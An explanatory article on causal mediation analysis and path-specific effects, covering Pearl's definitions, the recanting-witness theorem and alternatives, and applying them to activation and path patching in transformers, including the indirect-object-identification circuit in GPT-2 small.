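# Path-specific effects and path patching through sequential mediators in transformers

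## Mediation and the transformer as a causal graph

Path patching is a method for finding which routes inside a neural network carry information from input to output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, and researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It computes a path-specific effect, which is the part of a change in output that travels only along chosen routes. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not.

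### Direct and indirect effects

In a mediation problem, an experimenter changes the treatment and measures the outcome. A mediator is a variable that the treatment affects and that in turn affects the outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that has headaches as a side effect. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug is the treatment, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome. The total effect is the difference in recovery with and without the drug, when patients take whatever aspirin they would take in each case.

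An experimenter could isolate the direct effect by giving every patient the same dose of aspirin. Pearl calls the result a controlled direct effect, and it depends on the dose chosen. His natural direct effect instead holds each patient's aspirin at the dose they would take without the drug. Indirect effects are harder to isolate because there is no variable to hold constant that would block the direct route from drug to recovery. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the dose of aspirin they would have taken with it. Any change in recovery must then come through the aspirin.

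Let a stand for the treated value and a′ for the reference value. M(a) is the value of the mediator under a, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the treatment is a but the mediator has the value it would have had under a′. Such an expression is a nested counterfactual. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses the term "cross-world", because the treatment comes from one hypothetical world and the mediator from another. Pearl's definitions, which he averages over a population, are then:

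- natural direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)
- natural indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The natural direct and indirect effects do not in general add up to the total effect, Y(a) − Y(a′). Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural indirect effect of moving from a′ to a, minus the natural direct effect of moving back from a to a′. In a linear model, reversing the move only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the two effects do add up to the total. In other models, their sum can be far from the total effect. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero, yet the patient recovers with the drug and not without it.

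In medicine, nobody can observe these quantities for an individual. Pearl credits the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland with pointing out that this would require testing the same patients twice, once treated and once untreated. With a trained neural network, however, an experimenter can run the same sentence under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Researchers can therefore compute a network's nested counterfactuals directly instead of inferring them from population data.

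### The transformer as a graph

A GPT-type language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation between the input tokens and the logits in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each token position that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

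Attention heads and MLPs (small feed-forward networks) read from the residual stream and add to it. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while MLPs work on each position separately. A transformer block consists of a layer of attention heads followed by an MLP. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and none of them reads another's output. The usual textbook formula obscures this by stacking the results of all heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs produces the same result. Heads in different layers are ordered, since a later head reads a stream that already contains the earlier heads' outputs.

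This gives a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows without loops. Vig and colleagues describe the prompt as the common ancestor of all nodes and the output as their common descendant. Every head or MLP in between is a possible mediator. An arrow runs from each component to every component in a later layer, because the stream keeps what a component has added unless a later one cancels it. Layer normalization complicates this, because it rescales the stream before each component reads it, by a factor that depends on the whole stream. Changing one component's output therefore slightly alters how strongly later components receive all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis for simplicity.

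Even a small model has an enormous number of routes. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this research, has twelve blocks with twelve heads each. In each block, a route can pass through one head or skip them all, then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 choices per block and almost 10^17 routes in total, without distinguishing between token positions.

Mediation analysis also requires a numerical outcome. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of an incorrect one at the final position. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use it for all their tasks in *Slaying the Hydra*.

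### Noising and denoising

The two treatment values are two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour under study, and the matched corrupted prompt does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) pairs "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", so the outcome could be the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". Which components an experiment can find depends on the pair. A component that detects only that the text is English has the same value under both prompts, so swapping the values changes nothing. Finding it would require a corrupted prompt in another language.

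With a for the clean prompt and a′ for the corrupted one, activation patching comes in two directions.

1. In noising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and stores the output of component M. She then runs the clean prompt, but overwrites M's output with the stored value, and lets everything downstream recompute. The noising effect is the loss in output, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).
2. In denoising, she stores M's output from the clean prompt and inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt. The denoising effect is the gain in output, Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

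Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose C produces the right answer only if both A and B have their clean values, as in a logical AND. Noising either one then breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. Pearl's patient, who needs both drug and aspirin, is an example of this case. If C instead needs only one of the two, as in a logical OR, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does not break it, because the other is still clean.

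The gap is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use as their running example a network with two layers and skip connections, in which the second layer reads the input plus the first layer's output, and the final output adds up all three. Simple functions make it computable:

- f0(x) = 2x
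- s = x + f0(x)
- f1(s) = s²
- Y = x + f0 + f1

The sum s represents the residual stream after the first layer, and f0 and f1 are the components. The clean input is x = 1 and the corrupted input is x = 0.

| Run | x | f0 | s | f1 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with f0 at its corrupted value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted, with f0 at its clean value | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

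The total effect is 12. Noising f0 lowers the output from 12 to 2, an effect of 10, while denoising f0 raises it from 0 to 6. These effects differ by 4 because (x + f0)² contains the cross-term 2·x·f0, which equals 4 when both x and f0 have their clean values and 0 when either is zero. Noising f0 removes this term, but denoising f0 doesn't restore it because x is still 0 everywhere else in the network. Statisticians call this an interaction, the amount by which the joint effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects.

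Papers use the name "natural indirect effect" for both the denoising and the noising effect. With the clean prompt as treatment, Pearl's formula gives the denoising effect, which is 6 for f0. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) use the name for the noising effect, which is 10, and call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". They acknowledge in a footnote that this departs from Pearl, and justify it on the grounds that noising is more common in practice. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues use the terms the same way.

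The confusion predates interpretability research. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its active value, which is the noising direction, and traces the quantity to Robins and Greenland, who had called it the "total indirect effect". According to that chapter, Pearl later adopted the same definitions, but this is true only of his direct effect, not of the indirect effect he defined in 2001. *A First Course in Causal Inference* also uses the noising direction and mentions the other as an equally possible definition.

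Confusion can also arise, less obviously, when a paper keeps Pearl's formula but swaps the prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use an ordinary input as the reference and insert a value from a counterfactual input, so their "natural indirect effect" is usually a noising effect. Readers who meet the term have to check which prompt supplies the rest of the run. "Noising effect" and "denoising effect" are safer names because they specify which prompt that is.

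### One mediator at a time

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in a study of gender bias in GPT-2. For a prompt such as "The nurse said that", they measured the ratio of the probability of "he" as the next word to the probability of "she". In their example, this ratio rises from about 0.14 to about 13.1 when "man" replaces "nurse". They then kept the original sentence but gave a single neuron the value it would have had with "man" in the sentence. They did the same for attention heads with a different set of sentences, in which they exchanged "she" for "he". Because the original sentence shows the bias, it corresponds to the clean prompt, and these are noising experiments, although Vig and colleagues use Pearl's formula and terminology.

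In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads together matched the effect of changing all of them, and across the GPT-2 models the effects of single heads added up to within about 11% of their joint effect. For each of the top heads, the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total effect. Vig and colleagues show that this sum is exact if a head has the same effect whichever of the two sentences is used for the rest of the run. In the small network, f0 violates that condition by exactly the 4 points of interaction.

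For neurons, by contrast, the separate effects in GPT-2 small summed to only 4.0, while intervening on all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues interpreted this gap as synergy between neurons. However, part of it may come from their measure, a ratio of probabilities, because contributions that add in the logit difference multiply in that ratio.

A more basic difficulty is that earlier mediators feed later ones. In the small network, f1 is 9 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and only the final sum comes after it, so its noising and denoising effects are both 9. The noising effects of f0 and f1 add up to 19 and their denoising effects to 15, although the total effect is only 12. The sums exceed the total because f1 reads f0. Setting f0 to its corrupted value in the clean run lowers the output by 10, and 8 of those points come from f1 dropping from 9 to 1. Those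 8 points are counted again in f1's own effect of 9.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a corresponding warning that, in denoising, a late component's clean activation was computed from clean versions of everything before it. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, which combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but denoising the head alone does not. Someone who ran only this experiment would conclude that the head is irrelevant, even though the neuron cannot produce the answer without it.

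Scores for whole components also don't determine how those components are connected. Component A may influence the output C only through B, or it may influence C directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components cannot distinguish these two arrangements. Telling them apart requires changing what C receives from A while leaving what B receives from A unchanged, which is an intervention on a path rather than a component. Vig and colleagues had already named path-specific effects as a promising direction for further work.

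## Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

A natural indirect effect covers every path through the chosen mediator, and these paths can work in opposite directions. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether adequate prenatal care reduces preterm births by preventing pre-eclampsia, a blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. Care may also lead women to stop smoking, and smoking affects both pre-eclampsia and preterm birth. Earlier analyses found that the natural indirect effect through pre-eclampsia increased preterm births. One proposed explanation is that withdrawal symptoms after quitting make pre-eclampsia worse. If so, the harmful path through smoking could hide a benefit from care's direct effect on pre-eclampsia.

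Let A be prenatal care, W smoking, M pre-eclampsia and Y preterm birth, with 1 for the treated value of A and 0 for its reference value. A affects the other three variables, W affects M and Y, and M affects Y. This gives four paths:

- A → Y
- A → W → Y
- A → M → Y
- A → W → M → Y

A path-specific effect comes from changing the treatment along some of these paths while keeping its reference value along the others.

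### Choosing edges or paths

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl defined path-specific effects in *Identifiability of path-specific effects* (2005) by choosing edges of the graph. A first computation finds the value of every variable under the reference treatment and records it. A second computation changes the treatment and recomputes the variables in causal order, using the new value of a cause along each chosen edge and its recorded value along every other edge. The effect is the difference in Y between the two computations.

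To isolate A → M → Y, choose the edges A → M and M → Y. M then receives the new treatment from A but the reference value from W, so its value is M(1, W(0)). Y receives this value of M, and reference values from A and W. The path-specific effect is

Y(0, W(0), M(1, W(0))) − Y(0).

This effect holds the unchosen paths at 0, while Bai and colleagues hold them at 1. The two choices differ in the same way that denoising and noising effects do.

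Some sets of paths cannot be specified by choosing edges. Suppose the treatment reaches a variable V through either P or Q, and V reaches the outcome through either R or S. The paths P–V–R and Q–V–S together use every edge, but those edges also form the paths P–V–S and Q–V–R. Shpitser therefore extended the definition in 2013 to an arbitrary set of paths, usually written π.

We can compute Y for a set of paths π by working backwards from the outcome. For each direct cause of Y, we take the paths in π whose last edge runs from that cause to Y, remove that edge, and evaluate the cause for the shortened paths in the same way. If there are no such paths, the cause takes its reference value. The recursion stops at the treatment, which is 1 at the start of a path in π and 0 otherwise. In the example with P, Q, R and S, V needs two values, one computed with only P changed, which R reads, and one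 computed with only Q changed, which S reads.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) gives a more compact formula that sorts each variable's causes by whether the connecting edge lies on any chosen path. It gives the same results for the four paths in the prenatal care example. But when the chosen paths are P–V–R and Q–V–S, the formula, taken literally, would switch on all four routes, because every edge lies on a chosen path.

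### The theorem

For π = {A → W → M → Y}, the recursion gives Y(0, W(0), M(0, W(1))). Smoking appears twice, as W(0), its value without prenatal care, and as W(1), its value with prenatal care. Nobody can observe both for the same woman, so the question is whether data on many women can replace the missing observation.

A quantity is identifiable if any two models that produce the same distribution of data also give it the same value. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. A variable W is a recanting witness for π if the edge A → W begins both a path in π and a path outside π. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* explains the name by comparing W to a witness who changes her statement. W must have its reference value to block A → W → Y, but its treated value to transmit the treatment's effect along A →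 W → M → Y.

A variable can lie on both a chosen and an unchosen path without being a recanting witness, because the definition depends on the first edge. When π contains only A → M → Y, M also lies on the unchosen path A → W → M → Y. M receives treatment value 1 directly from A and the effect of treatment value 0 through W, so it takes a single value, M(1, W(0)).

The theorem assumes that no hidden variable affects two or more variables in the graph. It also assumes that the disturbances, the unmeasured influences that make W, M or Y differ between people with the same direct causes, are independent of one another.

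Under these assumptions, and without a recanting witness, the distribution of the nested counterfactual is a sum of products of observable probabilities. For A → M → Y, the probability that the outcome equals y is

Σ over w and m of P(y | A = 0, w, m) · P(m | A = 1, w) · P(w | A = 0).

The first and last factors come from untreated people and the middle one from treated people. The same method fails for A → W → M → Y because its last factor would have to be the joint probability of W(0) and W(1), and we never observe both in the same person.

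### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Two small models show that this failure is not a weakness of the formula. Neither has the direct edges A → M and A → Y, so the treatment acts only through W. In both, U is a fair coin with values 0 and 1, M copies W, and Y is M xor W, which is 1 if M and W differ and 0 otherwise. The models differ only in how the treatment acts on W.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
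|---|---|---|
| W under treatment 0 | U | U |
| W under treatment 1 | U | 1 − U |
| Y under either treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Y when M reads W(1) and Y reads W(0) directly | 0 | 1 |

The treatment has no effect in model 1 and flips W for every unit in model 2. Randomizing the treatment gives the same results in both models. Under either treatment, W is 1 half the time, M equals W, and Y is 0. If we fix W, M still equals W and Y is still 0. If we fix M instead, Y is 1 half the time, because W is still 1 half the time. Every experiment that gives each unit one treatment has the same results in both models, because M and Y follow the same rules in each and W has the same distribution under either treatment.

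The nested counterfactual, however, compares W(1) with W(0) for the same unit, and these are always equal in model 1 and always different in model 2. The effect along A → W → M → Y is therefore 0 in one model and 1 in the other, and ordinary experiments cannot determine which answer is correct, however much data they produce.

The argument does not depend on deterministic rules. Suppose that M copies W correctly 99% of the time, with errors independent of U. In both models, Y then equals 1 in 1% of cases under either treatment. The nested counterfactual equals 1 in 1% of cases in model 1 and in 99% in model 2.

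The data don't determine the correlation between W(0) and W(1), which is perfectly positive in model 1 and perfectly negative in model 2. The effect still has a definite value in each model. It could be computed directly by evaluating the same unit under both treatments, which an experimenter can do with a neural network.

### Edge consistency

A path-specific counterfactual is edge consistent if each edge leaving the treatment carries only one treatment value. Robins and colleagues note that this holds exactly when no chosen path shares its first edge with an unchosen path.

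In the prenatal care graph, the four paths have only three first edges, because A → W begins two of them. Of the 16 possible sets of paths, the 8 that contain both paths through smoking or neither are edge consistent. The path A → M → Y alone qualifies, and so do the two smoking paths together. The natural indirect effect through pre-eclampsia does not, because it includes A → W → M → Y but excludes A → W → Y.

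Edge consistency is not enough when there are hidden variables. If an unmeasured variable affects both M and Y, their responses to the treatment are linked even though M and Y are separate nodes. Shpitser's 2013 extension of the theorem groups variables linked by hidden common causes into districts. A district is recanting if a chosen path and an unchosen path both enter it directly from the treatment, even at different members. An effect is identifiable only if there is no recanting district and the total effect is identifiable. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression (2025)* points out that the witness and district criteria apply to nonparametric models, which don't restrict the form of the equations, and that they determine whether the effect can be expressed using only ordinary interventional distributions.

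An effect can be identifiable for a whole population but not within groups defined by a measured variable. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) gives an example in a graph with hidden variables.

Independence of the disturbances is a stronger assumption than it looks. Robins and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical trial of ivermectin, a drug against river blindness. Participants receive the drug or a placebo at random and have access to a clinic that treats a harmful side effect in the eye. People outside the trial decide whether to buy the drug and have no clinic. Some people are more willing than others to accept medical care. Inside the trial, this willingness affects vision through the clinic but doesn't affect who gets the drug. Outside the trial, it affects vision only through the decision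 to take the drug.

Willingness does not affect both the drug and vision in either setting, so an experiment that randomized trial membership and the drug would find no confounding. But the natural direct effect of trial membership depends on what people's vision would be if they had access to the clinic but made the drug choices they would have made outside the trial. Willingness affects both their vision with clinic access and their drug choices outside the trial, so the usual formula can give a wrong answer. No experiment on trial membership, drug and vision alone would reveal the error.

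### Splitting the treatment

Robins and colleagues avoid such combinations of hypothetical worlds by dividing the treatment into parts that someone could manipulate separately. Their main example is smoking, which may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only through blood pressure, and that the other components of cigarettes have no effect on blood pressure. Then a smoker's outcome if she had the blood pressure she would have had as a non-smoker is the same as her outcome if she smoked nicotine-free cigarettes. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could measure this outcome without setting blood pressure directly.

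In the ivermectin example, an experimenter could obtain the missing counterfactual by opening the clinic to people outside the trial. This changes the path through the clinic to vision without changing people's decisions about the drug.

An expanded graph splits the treatment into parts, with an arrow from the original treatment to each part and arrows from each part only to the variables it affects. If every edge leaving the treatment has its own part, any combination of values for the parts is edge consistent, and the existing data identify its effect if there are no hidden variables. Robins and colleagues caution that this graph may be only a formal device, since there may be no known real parts that each act on exactly one variable.

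Suppose smoking also affects a variable W, which affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. W is then a recanting witness. If only nicotine affects W, or only the other components do, data on ordinary smokers and non-smokers are enough to predict the result of the new trial, though the formula differs between the two cases. If both nicotine and the other components affect W, these data are not enough, because nobody in them was exposed to one without the other.

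Running the trial would give a definite result, but it would measure a different effect. With only nicotine removed, W would take a single value, which may match neither its value for smokers nor its value for non-smokers, and blood pressure and heart attacks would both respond to that value. In the coin models, Y would be 0 in every arm of such a trial however W responded, because M copies W. Splitting the treatment thus replaces a counterfactual that nobody can test with the effect of a real intervention, but it no longer divides the effect between the paths that separate after W.

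### Drawing a second value at random

Another way around the theorem is to let W take two values but draw them independently. Gong and Zhu (2021) take this approach in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, where they treat edges as channels that carry information. Each variable processes the information from its incoming edges, and an intervention changes what an edge carries. To study one path, they copy the variables along it and send the new treatment value through the copy. All other edges still carry the values that actually occurred.

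Their copied variables also receive fresh disturbances, with the same distribution as the originals but independent of them. For A → W → M → Y in the coin models, this means tossing a new coin, U′, for the second copy of W. M copies the result, and Y compares it with the original W, which depends on U. The two coins are independent, so Y is 1 half the time in both models. The effect is identifiable because the fresh coin removes the correlation that differed between the models. If the second copy used the original coin, the effect would again be unidentifiable.

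Leaving W out of the graph would not make the effect identifiable. W's disturbance affects both M and Y, so without W it becomes a hidden common cause, and M and Y form a recanting district. Gong and Zhu overlook this when they also argue that the recanting witness criterion is counterintuitive. They reason that without W, only an ordinary mediation problem with A, M and Y would remain, that its effects would be identifiable, and that measuring an additional variable should not make an effect harder to identify.

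Díaz proposed a related solution, the recanting twin, in 2023. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) compare it with the original effects, which they call natural path-specific effects, in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. The twin T(1) is a random draw from the distribution of W(1) among people with the same background characteristics, and T(0) is the corresponding draw for W(0). To measure the effect along A → W → Y, we change the W input to Y from W(1) to W(0) and hold the W input to M at T(1). For A → W → M → Y, we change the W input to M from W(1) to W(0) and hold the W input to Y at T(0).

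The four twin effects and a fifth term add up to the total effect. Díaz introduced the fifth term as a sign of whether the recanting witness problem is present. It is zero if W is missing any of the three arrows that make it a witness. A twin effect is also zero if its path has no effect on anyone.

The coin models show that the converse does not hold. All four twin effects and the fifth term are zero in both models. This is correct for model 1, where the treatment does nothing. In model 2, moving from treatment 1 to treatment 0 in the order that Le and colleagues use gives natural effects of −1 along A → W → Y and +1 along A → W → M → Y, which cancel in the total. The twin effects are still zero because the treatment flips every individual's W without changing the distribution of W.

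Le and colleagues show that twin and natural effects coincide if the outcome is linear in W and M, with no interaction between them. With an interaction, the effects can differ, depending on the interaction's strength, how strongly A affects W and W affects M, and the correlation between W(0) and W(1). The coin models are an extreme example, because xor makes the influence of M on Y depend entirely on W.

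To find out how often the difference matters, Le and colleagues simulated models on a grid of 320 parameter settings. Twin and natural effects agree by definition for the two paths that avoid W, so only the other two can differ. In the four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the two methods ranked the paths differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings. The abstract gives 56% as the upper end, but one scenario exceeds it. The two methods gave opposite signs for A → W → Y in 8% to 28% of settings, and for A → W → M → Y in 18% to 37%.

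The methods disagreed about ranking more often as the correlation between W(0) and W(1) became more negative. This correlation is also what distinguishes model 2 from model 1, and it cannot be determined from data on ordinary treatments. The fifth term can be determined from data, but it did not predict where the methods disagreed.

Le and colleagues chose the parameters without a particular application in mind, so these percentages do not estimate how often twin effects would mislead in practice. Some sign reversals also involved very small effects. When W and the outcome were both binary and the mediator continuous, the gap between effects of opposite sign was typically below 0.05. The signs must agree if a path changes the outcome in the same direction for everyone. For binary outcomes, Le and colleagues also derive a limit on the gap between the two effects, which researchers can calculate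 from data.

Twin effects are therefore a reasonable test of whether a path is active, as long as a zero is not taken as proof that it is inactive. They are less suited to deciding which path matters most. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) state the general objection to independent draws in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*. When a nested counterfactual uses W(0) in two places, both refer to the same person's value, and replacing one with a random draw breaks the connection between that person's characteristics. The same objection applies to Gong and Zhu's fresh disturbances. Both methods define an effect that can be identified from data, but that effect does not describe what would happen to a given individual if the treatment changed along one path.

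### Proxies for unmeasured variables

Two methods from 2026 keep the natural path-specific effect but use proxies, which are measured variables that carry information about an unmeasured one. Wu and colleagues consider a recanting witness, W, that researchers cannot measure, perhaps because of cost or privacy. They cannot evaluate the formula given above for A → M → Y, because every factor in it involves W. They replace the formula with three steps that use two proxies, here called K and L, among people with the same background characteristics.

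1. Among untreated people, find a function of K and M that has the same average as the outcome at every value of L and M.
2. Among treated people, find a function of K alone that has the same average as the first function at every value of L.
3. Average this second function over the values of K among untreated people.

The three steps correspond to the factors for Y, M and W in the formula. They work because L carries enough information about W that functions that match at every value of L must also match at every value of W. With discrete variables, each proxy needs at least as many categories as W. Researchers must also assume limits on how K and L relate to the other variables, for example that the treatment affects K only through W. Wu and colleagues still need to assume independence across hypothetical worlds, the kind of assumption that fails in the ivermectin example.

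Bai and colleagues use proxies for a different purpose. Their study of prenatal care has data on smoking, but not on women's exposure to violence, racism and discrimination, which may affect all four variables. They use two proxies to correct for these experiences, again assuming independence across worlds, but this time among women with the same unmeasured experiences.

Both methods identify the effect along A → M → Y. This effect is edge consistent, so smoking takes only one value and the conflict described by the theorem does not arise. It is the right quantity for asking whether care prevents preterm births by acting directly on pre-eclampsia, but neither method measures the effect along the path from care through smoking to pre-eclampsia. In both coin models, the treatment has no direct edge to M, so the effect along A → M → Y is zero, and even perfect proxies for W would not determine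 how much of the treatment's effect passes through M.

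## Path patching between a sender and a receiver

Researchers can compute nested counterfactuals directly in neural networks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this to introduce path patching, a procedure that measures how much one attention head, the sender, affects the output through chosen inputs to later components, the receivers. Later work generalized the procedure to any set of paths.

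Their task was indirect object identification. GPT-2 small should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference between the indirect object (Mary) and the subject (John). Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The corrupted prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name is repeated and there is no single plausible answer.

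### The four passes

An attention head has three inputs: the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the position it writes to with the keys at that position and every earlier one. How well each key matches the query determines how much of that position's value the head copies. A receiver is one of these three inputs, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

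1. Run the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and do the same.
3. Run the clean prompt again, with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalization. Save the input that each receiver would get, but keep the receiver's own output frozen.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replace each receiver's input with the saved one, and recompute everything after it.

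The effect is how much the logit difference falls from the ordinary clean run to the fourth pass. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 prompt pairs.

The third pass isolates the sender's effect on the receiver by freezing the other heads, which blocks paths through them. The fourth pass must unfreeze those heads because most receivers can affect the output only through later heads. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the fourth pass only converts the saved vector into logits.

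### The paths in the result

Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one, as before. Write H for the sender, K for all other heads and R for the receiver's input. The third pass computes

R* = R(a, H(a′), K(a)),

and the path-specific effect is

Y(a) − Y(a, R*).

The MLPs are not among the arguments of R, so they take whatever values follow from the prompt and the heads. This is a noising effect with the clean prompt as the reference state, and its paths have three stretches:

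- from the prompt to the sender, by every route, including routes through earlier heads
- from the sender to the receiver, along the residual stream and through any of the MLPs in between, but not through another head
- from the receiver to the output, by every route.

Wang and colleagues call the part of the path between sender and receiver direct, although it can contain many routes. For example, two MLPs lie between head 7.3 (head 3 in layer 7, counting both from zero) and the query of head 9.9. A route can use or skip each MLP, so there are four routes. From head 0.1 to the logits there are 12 MLPs, and so 4,096 routes. In the experiment, an MLP on such a route effectively has two outputs, a changed one for the receiver and the clean one for every other component that reads it.

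Each of these routes stays at one token position, so researchers have to patch the sender's output at the position where the receiver reads it. Wang and colleagues patched senders at the last token to study a head's query there, and at an earlier token to study its values there.

### What freezing changes

The small network from the first section shows how much the result of path patching depends on the third pass. The network's output is x + f0 + f1, where f1 is the square of x + f0. Its clean output is 12. Let f0 be the sender and the final sum the receiver. The third pass sets f0 to its corrupted value of 0 while x keeps its clean value of 1.

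| Treatment of f1 in the third pass | f1 | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at its clean value | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Recomputed | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Frozen at its corrupted value | 0 | 1 | 11 |

If f1 is another head, Wang and colleagues' procedure freezes it, and the effect of f0 is 2. If f1 is an MLP, the procedure recomputes it, and the effect is 10. Both numbers are correct, but only the second includes the path through f1. A researcher who forgets to freeze f1 when it is a head gets 10 instead of 2, and mistakes an effect that mostly runs through f1 for a direct effect of the sender. When the receiver is the logits and nothing is frozen, path patching is the same as activation patching of the sender.

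The last row comes from freezing f1 at its value from the wrong run. Nine of the 11 points are due to replacing f1 itself, so the result no longer isolates the sender's effect. Freezing too much in the fourth pass causes the opposite error. If a receiver affects the output only through later heads, holding those heads at their clean values makes its measured effect zero.

MLPs matter in GPT-2 small as well. Wang and colleagues knocked out components by replacing each one's output with its average over the corrupted prompts. Knocking out every MLP except the first lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, and knocking out the first alone also reversed its sign. So a strong connection they found between two heads may include substantial computation by the MLPs between them. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to future work.

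### The search backward from the logits

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, looking at each step for the heads that feed the ones they had just found. They first tested each head at the last token as the sender, with the logits as the receiver. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while corrupting 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

The first three attend mostly to the indirect object, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. To check this copying behavior, they applied the heads' copying weights to the residual stream at name tokens. The name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The other two heads, the "negative name movers", lower the logit of the names they attend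 to.

In the second step, Wang and colleagues looked for what makes the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. They tested only the queries, reasoning that the values appeared to be copies of the input tokens and that the indirect object comes too early in the sentence for its keys to hold much information about the task. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a strong effect through the queries. Corrupting all four along this route made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

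The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so the third step tested senders at that token, with the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers. It found two heads that attend back to the first "John" and two that attend to the token just after it. The latter two are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Testing the S-inhibition heads' keys as receivers added three heads with less clear attention patterns. A final step used the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John" as receivers and found two heads that attend to the previous token.

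Path patching located these connections but did not show what information they carry. To find out, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' whole outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Randomizing the information about which name was repeated lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the information about where that name had first appeared lowered it to −0.99. The name movers therefore rely more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself.

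The finished circuit has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues show the path-patching effects of single heads only in plots, but they tabulate the circuit's logit difference after removing whole classes of heads.

| Class | Heads | Role | Circuit's logit difference without the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the subject's name to the next token | 1.31 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect the repeated name and pass on its earlier position | 0.60 |
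| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by way of the previous token heads | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are knocked out | Not tested as a class alone |

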